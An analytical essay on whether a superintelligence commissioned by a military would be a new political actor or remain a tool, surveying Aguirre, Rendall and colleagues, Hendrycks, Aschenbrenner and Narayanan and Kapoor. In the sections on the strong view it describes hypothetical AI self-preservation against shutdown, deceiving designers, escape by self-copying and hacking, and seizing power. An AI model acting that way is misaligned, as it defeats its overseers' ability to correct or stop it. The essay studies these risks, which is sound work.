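# Would a superintelligence built by a military be a new kind of actor, unlike governments and institutions?

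## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. As of December 2026 there is no public sign that anyone has built one. Researchers in AI, philosophy and international relations disagree about the political status such a system would have if a government had it built for its armed forces. It might be a very powerful weapon under that government's control, or a separate party that other governments would have to deal with roughly as they now deal with each other.

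Suppose one country's defence ministry commissions a superintelligence to plan operations, design weapons and run its cyber forces, and a rival government learns that the system works. If the rival now faces a stronger version of the same state, it can respond in familiar ways. It can build up its own forces, look for allies and bargain with the other side's leaders, assuming that any agreement they sign will bind the system as it binds their air force. If the rival faces a new party, those leaders' promises are only as reliable as their control over the system, and someone has to find out what the system itself is pursuing. The two governments might even share an interest in containing it.

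The literature considers both possibilities. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive lead could turn a world of separate powers into a hierarchy with itself at the top, but that a superintelligence outside human control might "itself become the hierarch". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list states, terrorists and AI systems as threats to national security. On their account, the difference may not matter much to the rival while the project is under way, because the rival has a reason for sabotage whether the state building the system would keep control and endanger its rivals or lose control and endanger everyone. The difference would matter much more once the system was running and the rival had to decide whom to bargain with.

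### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence lies beyond that threshold. An AGI in a military headquarters would be like one or many more good staff officers, while a superintelligence would reason in ways its colleagues could not follow. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

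In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster, so it might do a year of war planning in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, in the way that humans are cleverer than other animals.

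Collective superintelligence matters most for a comparison with governments, because governments are already made up of many smaller minds. Bostrom counts firms and countries as collective intelligences, though none comes close to his threshold for superintelligence, and there is no such precedent for a quality superintelligence.

People disagree about how the second threshold would follow the first. In what researchers call an intelligence explosion, AI systems help to design better AI systems, which help to design still better ones, and the improvement extends from software to chips and the factories that make them. The systems could also copy themselves until they outnumber people as well as outperform them. Sceptics reply that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. Rendall and colleagues treat both fast and slow progress as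 possible. The pace matters a great deal to the rival government, because slow progress would give it years to adapt.

### "Super Intelligence" in the US government's usage

Since September 2026, the word has also been used as another name for artificial intelligence, regardless of any threshold. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, President Donald Trump called on the United States to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". His reason, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later he signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the new term in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

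The order's full text, available in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that this meaning covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined objectives", which would probably include a spam filter. Because the objectives are human-defined, the definition suits a tool, and a system that set its own objectives would fit it badly.

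Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art", and the two meanings conflicted immediately. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the target as "one type of AI", but under the president's usage the word would cover all AI.

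The Pentagon followed on 13 November, when it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the "Super Intelligence Office". Its head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. The renaming changed only the label. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, the department promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue without interruption, and the Marine Corps had already told its personnel that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, under the same rules. The programmes are recognisable products of the mid-2020s: an intelligence and targeting platform called Maven Smart System, a central data hub, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives service members access to commercial AI models. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence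 Office*, which relays a report by the trade publication Breaking Defense, adds that systems of the kind the technology community has long called superintelligence do not currently exist. The new name is therefore no evidence that the Pentagon owns such a system or is building one.

The official meaning may change again. Trump's order gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that only Congress can change the statute and that nothing in the order requires the White House to publish the proposal. Trump has also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US listed companies, will make the term mandatory, but neither the White House nor the commission had offered details when The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)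 was published. This report uses superintelligence, as one lower-case word, in its older sense, and marks the government's term with capitals and quotation marks.

### Actors, tools and agents

In international relations, an actor is a party that forms aims, chooses among possible actions, and makes choices that others must take into account. A hurricane can ruin a country, but it is not an actor because it forms no aims. An aircraft carrier changes what its owner can do, but it is a tool, a thing whose effects follow the aims of whoever uses it. A foreign admiral who wants to know where it will go next therefore studies the government that sends it. The definition does not require consciousness, so someone can think a machine would be an actor without thinking it would feel anything.

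States are the standard example of an actor. A state controls territory and armed force, has procedures for reaching decisions in its own name, and can sign a treaty that still holds after the people who signed it have left office. Much of what a state does can be understood without knowing anything about the individuals inside it. In the usual account, given by Hendrycks and colleagues, no central authority stands above states and help from others is uncertain, so each relies on its own strength for safety, whether or not it wants to dominate anyone. Companies count as actors for similar reasons, on a smaller scale. A large company owns assets, plans years ahead, bargains with governments and sometimes refuses them. States and companies are both called group agents, meaning organisations that can hold aims and act on them as a unit. Some writers conclude that states and corporations are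 already artificial agents.

"Agent" has a second, narrower meaning in the study of delegation. The principal delegates a task and the agent carries it out. The agent may have different interests from the principal, or better information. For example, a minister is the principal of a general, who knows the front far better and may prefer a longer campaign. With a commissioned superintelligence, the public or the ruler delegates to the ministry, the ministry to a contractor, and the contractor, in effect, to the machine.

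Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its builders or users intend. A contractor and a ministry may intend different things, so a system could be aligned with one but not the other. Those who expect alignment to be hard often appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final aims would seek the same means, such as resources, influence and continued operation. For example, an air defence system and a supply planning system have little in common, but neither can do its job if somebody switches it off.

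Two more terms describe the relative strength of parties. A balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no party can impose its will on all the others. The phrase usually refers to countries, but it also applies to groups within one country, such as a president, a legislature, the courts and the army. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, which ends the balance. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from a smaller lead that would let a state subdue adversaries by other means but not neutralize their nuclear deterrents.

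AI makes either condition hard to recognise from outside. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same facts and each conclude that it would win a war.

### Three tests for a new kind of actor

Writers who call a military superintelligence a new kind of actor don't all mean the same thing by "new." Three tests help separate their claims, and a superintelligence that passes a test counts as new in that respect.

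An actor is new in composition if it is not made of people. Armies, ministries and companies are made of people, who get tired, leak documents, retire and occasionally disobey. A machine that did the work of a general staff would be new in this sense.

An AI system is independent if it pursues aims that its builders did not choose or no longer want, and they have no working way to correct it. A system that does whatever the ministry last told it is not independent, however clever it is.

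The restraint test is whether the checks that work on governments would also work on the superintelligence. Inside a country, those checks include elections, courts, budgets and officials who refuse to carry out orders. Between countries, they include deterrence, sanctions and treaties. A superintelligence that none of these could restrain would count as a new kind of actor by this test.

Some existing things pass one test and fail another. A naval mine passes the composition test because it contains no people, but it fails the independence test because it has no aims. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company that fought for the Russian state with state funding, passes the independence test. By June 2023, when its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his columns towards Moscow, Wagner had acquired aims that its sponsors could not change by giving an order. It fails the composition test because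 it consisted of people, and the restraint test because a negotiated deal, backed by the threat of force, stopped the march in about a day.

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about independence. Someone who regards the system as a tool can accept that it would contain no people and still maintain that its aims would be whatever the ministry gave it. A system could also remove a restraint on a ruler without being independent. If it were perfectly obedient, the ruler might no longer need obedient soldiers, and an old check on the ruler's power would then fail even though the machine had no aims of its own. The answers are matters of degree. A system that its builders could retrain, but only with months of work and some risk of making matters worse, would fall somewhere in between.

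### How things stood in late 2026

The imagined ministry orders a superintelligence, while real defence ministries currently buy much less capable systems from companies. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence were under way, and that many of the world's most powerful corporations were paying for them. The name refers to the US government's project to build the atomic bomb. Advocates of a government programme on that model have included the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended one to Congress in 2024 with AGI as its goal.

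The US government's own documents are consistent with this. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, Trump credited the country's lead to "our AI industry". The CDAO, before it was renamed, described its approach as "rapidly harnessing advanced private sector AI". According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, the June order also provides for the government to see powerful new models up to 30 days early; an earlier draft had allowed 90. A state that trained the leading models itself would not need a preview of them. So a military system would probably have a private builder and a government user, each with some control over it. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic showed that the two can come into conflict.

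People disagree about how close anyone is to AGI, let alone superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined estimate gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that estimated dates have since quickly become earlier, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few, including some writing in *Nature* in 2026, maintain that it has already arrived. Part of this disagreement must come from definitions, since people who define AGI differently can look at the same system and give different dates. The survey is also three years old, and AI coding agents have since taken on a crucial part of engineering AI.

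More than half of the survey's participants thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. If they are right, a defence ministry could buy a capable assistant and, before the procurement contract ends, own a system its officers cannot understand.

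## The view that it would be an actor in its own right, beyond its builders' command

Some writers think a ministry that built a superintelligence would legally own the system but not control it. Its officers would still issue instructions, and the system might still carry them out, but the instructions would no longer determine what happened. The fullest recent case for this view is Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025). According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Aguirre is a physicist at UC Santa Cruz and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental organisation that studies powerful technologies. He is not neutral, since the institute published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

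### Aguirre's argument that nobody could control it

Aguirre begins with what control would have to mean. He requires five properties before he will call human control meaningful. For the defence ministry imagined earlier, they would come to roughly this:

- Comprehensibility: officers can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification: they can change what it is trying to achieve, for instance when the government changes its war aims.
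- Behavioural boundaries: they can rule out certain actions, such as attacks on a neighbour's hospitals, and the system keeps to the rule.
- Decision override: they can reverse a particular decision while the rest of the system goes on working.
- Emergency shutdown: they can switch the whole thing off.

A minister has something like all five kinds of control over a general staff, though imperfectly. Generals explain their plans, accept new orders, work under rules of engagement and can lose their jobs. Aguirre argues that nobody could have this level of control over a superintelligence.

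He distinguishes control from alignment, a term he considers imprecise and often confused with control. A controlled system would do what the ministry wanted even if its own aims differed. He notes that governments have put enormous effort into building control systems for their most powerful weapons, and he thinks developers of superintelligence owe everyone an equally clear account of how theirs would stay under control.

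One of three arguments for this view is that control is adversarial by nature. The overseer tries to hold the system within limits, but the system is faster, more strategic and more capable, which makes the contest "a losing proposition regardless of initial constraints". The argument assumes that the system would gain something by escaping those limits. The usual reason for expecting this is instrumental convergence. Without some such reason, the system would be difficult to control but would not be an adversary.

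Aguirre then argues that even with perfect alignment, control would be "either impossible or meaningless", because people and the system would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought. He imagines a human chief executive whose rapidly expanding company runs fifty times faster than the executive does. A fifteen-minute briefing takes twelve and a half hours of company time. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten ordinary working weeks, and some of the questions waiting in the morning are about decisions it needed two months ago.

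In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) writes that the staff of such a company would find well-meaning ways around their boss and shift as much authority as they could to people who can act in real time. The chief executive would keep the title and the legal right to overrule anyone, but even with loyal staff, each ruling would come too late to matter. Clark, who works at Anthropic and so helps build the kind of systems that worry Aguirre, calls the analogy "quite persuasive". The ratio of fifty may be too low, since Aguirre (2023) wrote in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

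A company's staff go on working while the boss sleeps, but the analogy overlooks that operators can pause a computer and make it wait for approval. A ministry could run its system only as fast as its officers could follow. That would reduce a superintelligence to a slow adviser, however, and a rival that let its own system run freely might gain an advantage. The argument from speed is therefore strongest when the overseer has a competitor.

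Aguirre's remaining argument is that competition and other pressures outside the system work against robust control, even where engineers know how to build it. Developers are racing one another, businesses save money by delegating to machines, and autonomous systems might spread without anyone's permission. On this argument, a defence ministry is an especially bad customer because its purpose is to compete with rivals.

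He supports this with results from control theory and computer science, and with evidence of deception and resistance to shutdown in current AI systems. He also expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to be much quicker than people commonly assume, and thinks we are far closer to building a superintelligence than to controlling one.

Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly absorb power rather than bestow it "as a tool does". In the ministry, this might happen through a series of sensible decisions. The planners let the system draft the plans, then stop checking the drafts because they can no longer find mistakes in them, and after some years nobody is left who could write a plan without it. Aguirre therefore considers a race to superintelligence self-defeating. The winner "would not control or possess it for long if at all", and the race would only determine who released an uncontrollable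 power into the world. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, calls full AGI "a new species of intelligence", so the break with earlier technology would come even before superintelligence.

Aguirre accepts that a superintelligence might be controllable if developers used formally verified systems, meaning software whose properties engineers have proved mathematically, and expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks developers would have to reverse their present priorities and practices almost completely to do this. His claim is therefore about how developers are working now, and a government with enough patience could in principle choose a different approach.

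If the argument from conflict succeeds, the system passes the independence test. The argument from speed shows less, because a perfectly aligned system would still be pursuing the ministry's aims. It would become independent only if the ministry changed its mind and could not make the system follow. Aguirre's standard for control is also stricter than the independence test. Officers who could not understand their system would lack meaningful control by his definition, but the system would not be independent if they could still switch it off.

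### A superintelligence at the top of the hierarchy

International relations scholars call the present world an anarchy because no authority stands above states. Rendall and colleagues think a hierarchy could replace it. If an uncontrolled superintelligence took the top place in that hierarchy, the state that built the system would be subordinate to it, as other states would be.

They describe the system in the terms their field uses for states. To stop anyone switching it off, it could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain leverage. It would also be conducting a foreign policy if it made offers to governments. Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, whom they cite, suggests that it might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that had little to lose, and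 promise to help them dominate the world.

Rendall and colleagues also foresee a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. People could stop a hostile system only before it reached superintelligence. If the system anticipated this, both sides might have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Governments have faced security dilemmas with other governments, but never with weapons such as their own missiles.

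Their argument is especially strong for a system built for a military. States and leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, and states that do not prioritize power are likely to lose influence to those that do. The most powerful systems would then tend to come from governments that wanted to expand their influence, and those governments would want systems that were good at gaining it. A system that stopped answering to its government would still be good at gaining influence.

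Rendall and colleagues don't say that any of this must happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more certain, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The word "anyone" implies that the builder's nationality and intentions make no difference, even if the builder is a defence ministry. Rendall and colleagues cite the book to explain why good intentions might not be enough. Training rewards a system for doing what its trainers want, but many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, and the trainers mostly cannot tell which of them the system has acquired. The ministry could therefore test its system for years, be satisfied every time, and still not know what goals the system had.

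Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh wrote in a 2024 essay in *Isonomia Quarterly*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". They treat its control as a problem for republican constitutionalism, the tradition of political thought about how to arrange institutions so that nobody holds unchecked power. This bears on the restraint test, because constitutional checks assume that the party under restraint is not overwhelmingly stronger than the others together. A president who defies a court needs soldiers and officials to get away with it, but a party with godlike powers would not need them.

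The political scientist James Fearon has questioned whether superintelligence would confer such powers. As Rendall and colleagues report, he argues that a state could protect its nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a superintelligence might be an independent actor and still be constrained by nuclear deterrence, as great powers are now.

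### Weaker senses in which AI is an actor

Other scholars already call AI an actor, but in a much weaker sense. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose that certain advanced AI systems are a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They describe the claim as functional and leave aside whether AI is conscious or has moral status. They use corporations as their precedent. Courts came to treat companies as actors because people were already negotiating with them and regulating them, and nobody had to settle first whether a company had a mind.

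They count something as an actor when others must orient their behaviour around what it does, when they treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and when they "cannot easily bypass or override its influence". A fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze an account qualifies, as does a navigation system that sends millions of drivers down different roads. A market does not, because it has no clear boundary and nobody can attribute a particular decision to it.

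How hard a system is to override depends on who is trying, so meeting that part of the criterion does not necessarily mean the builders have lost control. A customer with a frozen account cannot easily overrule the bank's fraud-detection system, but the bank can retrain or replace it. A military planning system could likewise be an actor to everyone it affected and remain a tool to the ministry that ran it. The criterion is also easy to meet. If a navigation system counts as an actor, calling a military superintelligence one does not show that it would be a separate party from its government.

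Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues identify one way that even the owner's control could weaken. Organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system, train staff to work with it and buy other equipment that depends on it, until removing it would be highly disruptive. A headquarters could become this dependent on software far less capable than a superintelligence. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend checks and balances among the four actors, modelled on the separation of powers and on federalism, which makes sense only if the other three can still restrain the AI. They limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies and treat authoritarian states as a separate inquiry.

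*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) reaches a similar position from legal theory. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, expects AI agents to take on three roles in the legal system. He illustrates them with a start-up whose founder hands the work to a team of AI agents. One agent scrapes websites for market research, possibly in breach of their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas, and a third writes glowing forecasts for investors that might amount to fraud. The law does not recognise these agents as persons, but their conduct either complies with the law or breaks it, and in this practical sense they are subjects of law.

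AI systems become users of law when they sign a contract to buy data or want a refund from a supplier who never delivered it. Since they have no standing in court, they might have to hire a human to act for them, and Kolt notes that several websites already offer people for this purpose. AI systems also become makers of law when officials let them draft or interpret it. A Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges have used it in preparing their opinions. Kolt also cites Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" to guide the behaviour of its Claude models and lists several of those models among the document's authors.

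All of these roles are compatible with human control. The start-up's founder leaves the agents unsupervised but could start supervising them at any time. Anthropic's staff invited the models to contribute to the constitution and could have rejected their suggestions.

Kolt comes closer to the strong view when he asks what would make a superhuman agent obey the law. Legal systems rely partly on punishment, which for an AI agent could mean confiscating its assets, disabling it or destroying it. Developers may not want to build in penalties that would cost them money. The threat may not deter an agent whose motives are unlike those of a person or a company. And if the agent is more capable than people, disabling it may be impossible in practice. Kolt considers an alternative from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that people in a working legal system treat its rules as standards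 for their own conduct, even when nobody is there to punish them. Kolt leaves open whether engineers can give an AI agent that attitude.

### What the strong view has to assume

It is easier to show that a superintelligence would be an independent actor than to show that it would rule. The Wagner Group was independent by June 2023 but came nowhere near governing Russia. To stand at the top of a world hierarchy, a superintelligence would need more than aims that its builders could not correct. It would also need abilities far beyond ours in nearly everything that matters to power and some way to act outside the ministry's computers, and it would have to face no rival strong enough to stop it.

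The assumption about aims is the most disputed. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In the expert survey of the same year, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, whether superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Nobody has observed such a system, so these opinions mainly show that specialists take the possibility seriously. Some philosophers have suggested that a superintelligence might instead adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and ideally rational. It would then be benevolent, and might refuse to fight for the ministry that had ordered it as a weapon.

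Specialists also disagree about whether anyone would notice misaligned aims in time. Rendall and colleagues point out that such a system would have reason to deceive its designers. They add that an initially aligned system may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that are not. The strong view holds only if the builders miss the problem or cannot fix it, and their care and skill would affect how likely that is.

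Even an independent superintelligence might not subjugate anyone. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to explore other ways powerful agents come to coexist. If the essay is right, governments would be dealing with a new party and could reach some accommodation with it. But the essay is about agents that each have substantial power relative to the others. If Deudney and Singh are right about the gap between people and a superintelligence, people would have little to bargain with, and the outcome would depend on what the system wanted.

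### Whether gorillas and children prove anything

Much of the strong view's appeal comes from comparisons. Rendall and colleagues write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They say that expecting people to control a superintelligence determined to thwart them is like expecting small children to control an adult. They also quote Stephen Hawking, who imagined someone in charge of a hydroelectric project flooding an anthill and drowning the ants, despite having nothing against them.

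A sceptic can fairly object that none of this is evidence. Nobody has measured how far a superintelligence would exceed us, and a writer who wanted a different conclusion could choose different animals to compare. In a related complaint, Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of.

The comparisons are still useful because each removes a bad reason for feeling safe, though the objection is right that they don't prove the danger is likely. Some people cannot think how a superintelligence would defeat us and infer that it could not. Gorillas could have reasoned the same way about rifles, and they would have been wrong. Rendall and colleagues give Fearon a similar answer, that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Hawking's comparison with ants counters another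 mistake, the belief that a system would have to hate people to harm them.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because the adult in it is already "determined to thwart them", which is the disputed assumption about aims. Most adults are not like that, and parents care for babies who have no power over them at all. Babies depend entirely on what their parents want. A government that depended on a superintelligence in the same way would be in a frightening position, but not necessarily a fatal one.

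Conitzer's *Ant Aligned Humans* asks what it would take for humans to be aligned with ants, in the sense of doing what the ants wanted by the ants' own concepts rather than what humans thought best for them. In one scenario, the humans fail to stop a disease from spreading, although they could have found many ways to do so by spending time learning about the world. Although the example makes no prediction about AI, it shows that a ministry could get a perfectly obedient superintelligence and waste most of its abilities. To use the rest, the ministry would have to let the system act on ideas its officers did not have.

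*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it "typically rebuilds the environment to suit its own ends", and that the weaker party often loses all say over its future. Such historical precedents are good evidence about what happens when parties with very unequal power want different things, but much poorer evidence about whether a superintelligence would want something different from its builders. The weaker side in those encounters had no part in forming the stronger side's aims, whereas a military could at least try to shape the aims of a superintelligence it built.

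## The views that it would remain a tool in human hands

Other writers expect people to remain the only actors, however capable the machine becomes. They think the rival government should keep studying the ministry, because the system would do what the ministry used it for. They disagree about how much such a tool would change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that it would let one state dominate the rest, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree on one important condition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity did, over decades and through the institutions that adopt it.

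### The most powerful weapon yet

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his 165 pages of essays, so he had a business interest in the future he described.

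Aschenbrenner called superintelligence the most powerful weapon people would ever have developed, mainly because of the other weapons it would invent. A government that had it would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night on military research. If they made a century of progress in less than a decade, the armed forces would get a new generation of equipment every couple of years. Robot factories would then build the new designs in enormous numbers.

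Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in guided munitions, sensors and stealth, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI systems improved each other fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

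The war is good evidence that a lead of decades in weapons can decide a campaign, but much weaker evidence that a year's lead in AI would produce such a lead, because people have to test the designs, manufacture them and train crews to use them. The coalition had done all of that before the fighting started. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that many frictions could slow things down, but answered that a decisive advantage would not require "godlike advances". He also expected the leading state to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sending in tiny drones and building missile defences on a huge scale. Fearon's doubts about superintelligence apply most directly to this claim.

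In this argument, someone is always using the system. Aschenbrenner, for instance, feared that a dictator could command a robotic army that always obeyed. But he also thought that controlling billions of superintelligent agents was an unsolved problem, and that a careless project might produce a system that tried to seize control from its overseers.

This is partly why Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead. Developers with a two-year lead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that their systems were safe, while developers with a two-month lead would probably keep going. So on his account, a superintelligence remains a tool if its builders have enough time to make it safe and use that time well, and he thought a close race would deprive them of that time.

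### What came of his forecast

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast of what officials would do once they understood the technology. He also thought they would be right, because a start-up could not keep out Chinese intelligence and competition would push it to rush past safety problems. He wanted the country's most powerful weapon to be commanded by the government, which had courts, laws and officers who could refuse illegal orders, rather than by a chief executive.

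He expected AI labs, cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than to simple nationalisation. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He pointed out that even this would leave private companies with an unusually large role, since such companies make components for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

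The idea has gained supporters since then, including the congressional commission that recommended an AGI programme in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) presented a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project. It warned that this would not be easy, and claimed that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab.

The government has so far bought AI from several companies without merging them. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. By late 2026 there was no public sign of a merged lab or a secure site for its researchers, and the June executive order gave the government only an early look at companies' models.

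Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed, because his dates run to 2028. The contracts fit his prediction about defence contracting, but they are weak evidence for the forecast, since the Pentagon would also buy AI if AI never became more than good office software. A merger under government direction would be much stronger evidence. A secret project is possible, and Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But it would be hard to hide a merger of companies that are still releasing competing products.

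### A strategic monopoly, if the state keeps control

Hendrycks and colleagues call the outcome Aschenbrenner expected a "strategic monopoly" on power, a decisive advantage that would leave even nuclear-armed rivals at the holder's mercy. They suggest several ways AI might bring this about. Better sensors could make the ocean "transparent", exposing submarines, and AI systems might pinpoint mobile missile launchers on land. A missile shield could stop whatever the victim fired back. They concede that some of the most important weapons are probably impossible to foresee.

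They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The comparison fits the tool view in one respect, because the Spaniards used weapons that had no plans of their own. It is weaker evidence of what technology can do by itself, because the Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population they were fighting.

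Hendrycks and colleagues make the monopoly conditional on the state succeeding in "producing and controlling" the AI, and they don't assume that it would. They distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, where each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They consider getting current AI systems to follow instructions a tame problem, but steering a large population of AI systems as they rapidly evolve during an intelligence explosion a wicked one.

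This makes their condition harder to meet than it may seem. A state would be most likely to gain a monopoly by letting its systems improve each other quickly, which is also when they expect control to be hardest. Aguirre thinks the condition cannot be met at the end of a race, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave the question open.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, by which they mean a tool that people can and should continue to control, without needing drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs to do so. They reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. Their use of "normal" has confused some readers, but it does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity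 and the internet as normal technologies.

They also think that superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea. So they claim only that the advanced AI we can sensibly prepare for will be a tool, not that a military superintelligence would be one. They decline to predict what might come after that advanced AI.

Their view rests partly on a distinction between intelligence and power. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that intelligence is poorly defined, especially between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They say AI's effects depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Over thousands of years, people have gained power by making tools, while their brains have changed very little. A fair comparison would therefore be between an AI system and a team of trained officers with good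 software, who would improve as the software did.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, replies that size, like intelligence, is hard to define. Whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person might depend on whether we measure length or weight. But a jumbo jet is bigger than a person by either measure. Similarly, if an AI system were far enough ahead of people, the difficulty of measuring intelligence would not matter.

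I think this answers the complaint about measurement but not the point about power. A brilliant strategist without a command cannot move a battalion, but a defence ministry orders a system in order to give it something like a command. To run the ministry's cyber forces, the system needs access to networks and permission to act on them. It would then have power, even though intelligence alone would not have produced it.

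### Why they expect people to keep control

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long chain of events links a new capability to its effects on society. Organisations can intervene at many points along that chain. Many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, in laws, budgets and procedures, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

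Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control an AI system without first aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They have in mind familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and fail-safes. In the imagined ministry, the system might be able to propose an attack but have no connection to the missiles, and a separate team might review its records. The planners would not need to know the system's real goals if it could do little without them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of everyone's work.

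Aguirre would answer that supervisors cannot keep up with a system so much faster than they are. The two sides partly have different machines in mind, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not accept that a system would outclass well-equipped people at most tasks. They also say that the limits on AI "are (and should be)" outside the system, which combines a prediction with a recommendation. A ministry that feared losing a war might ignore the recommendation and give the system direct access to its weapons.

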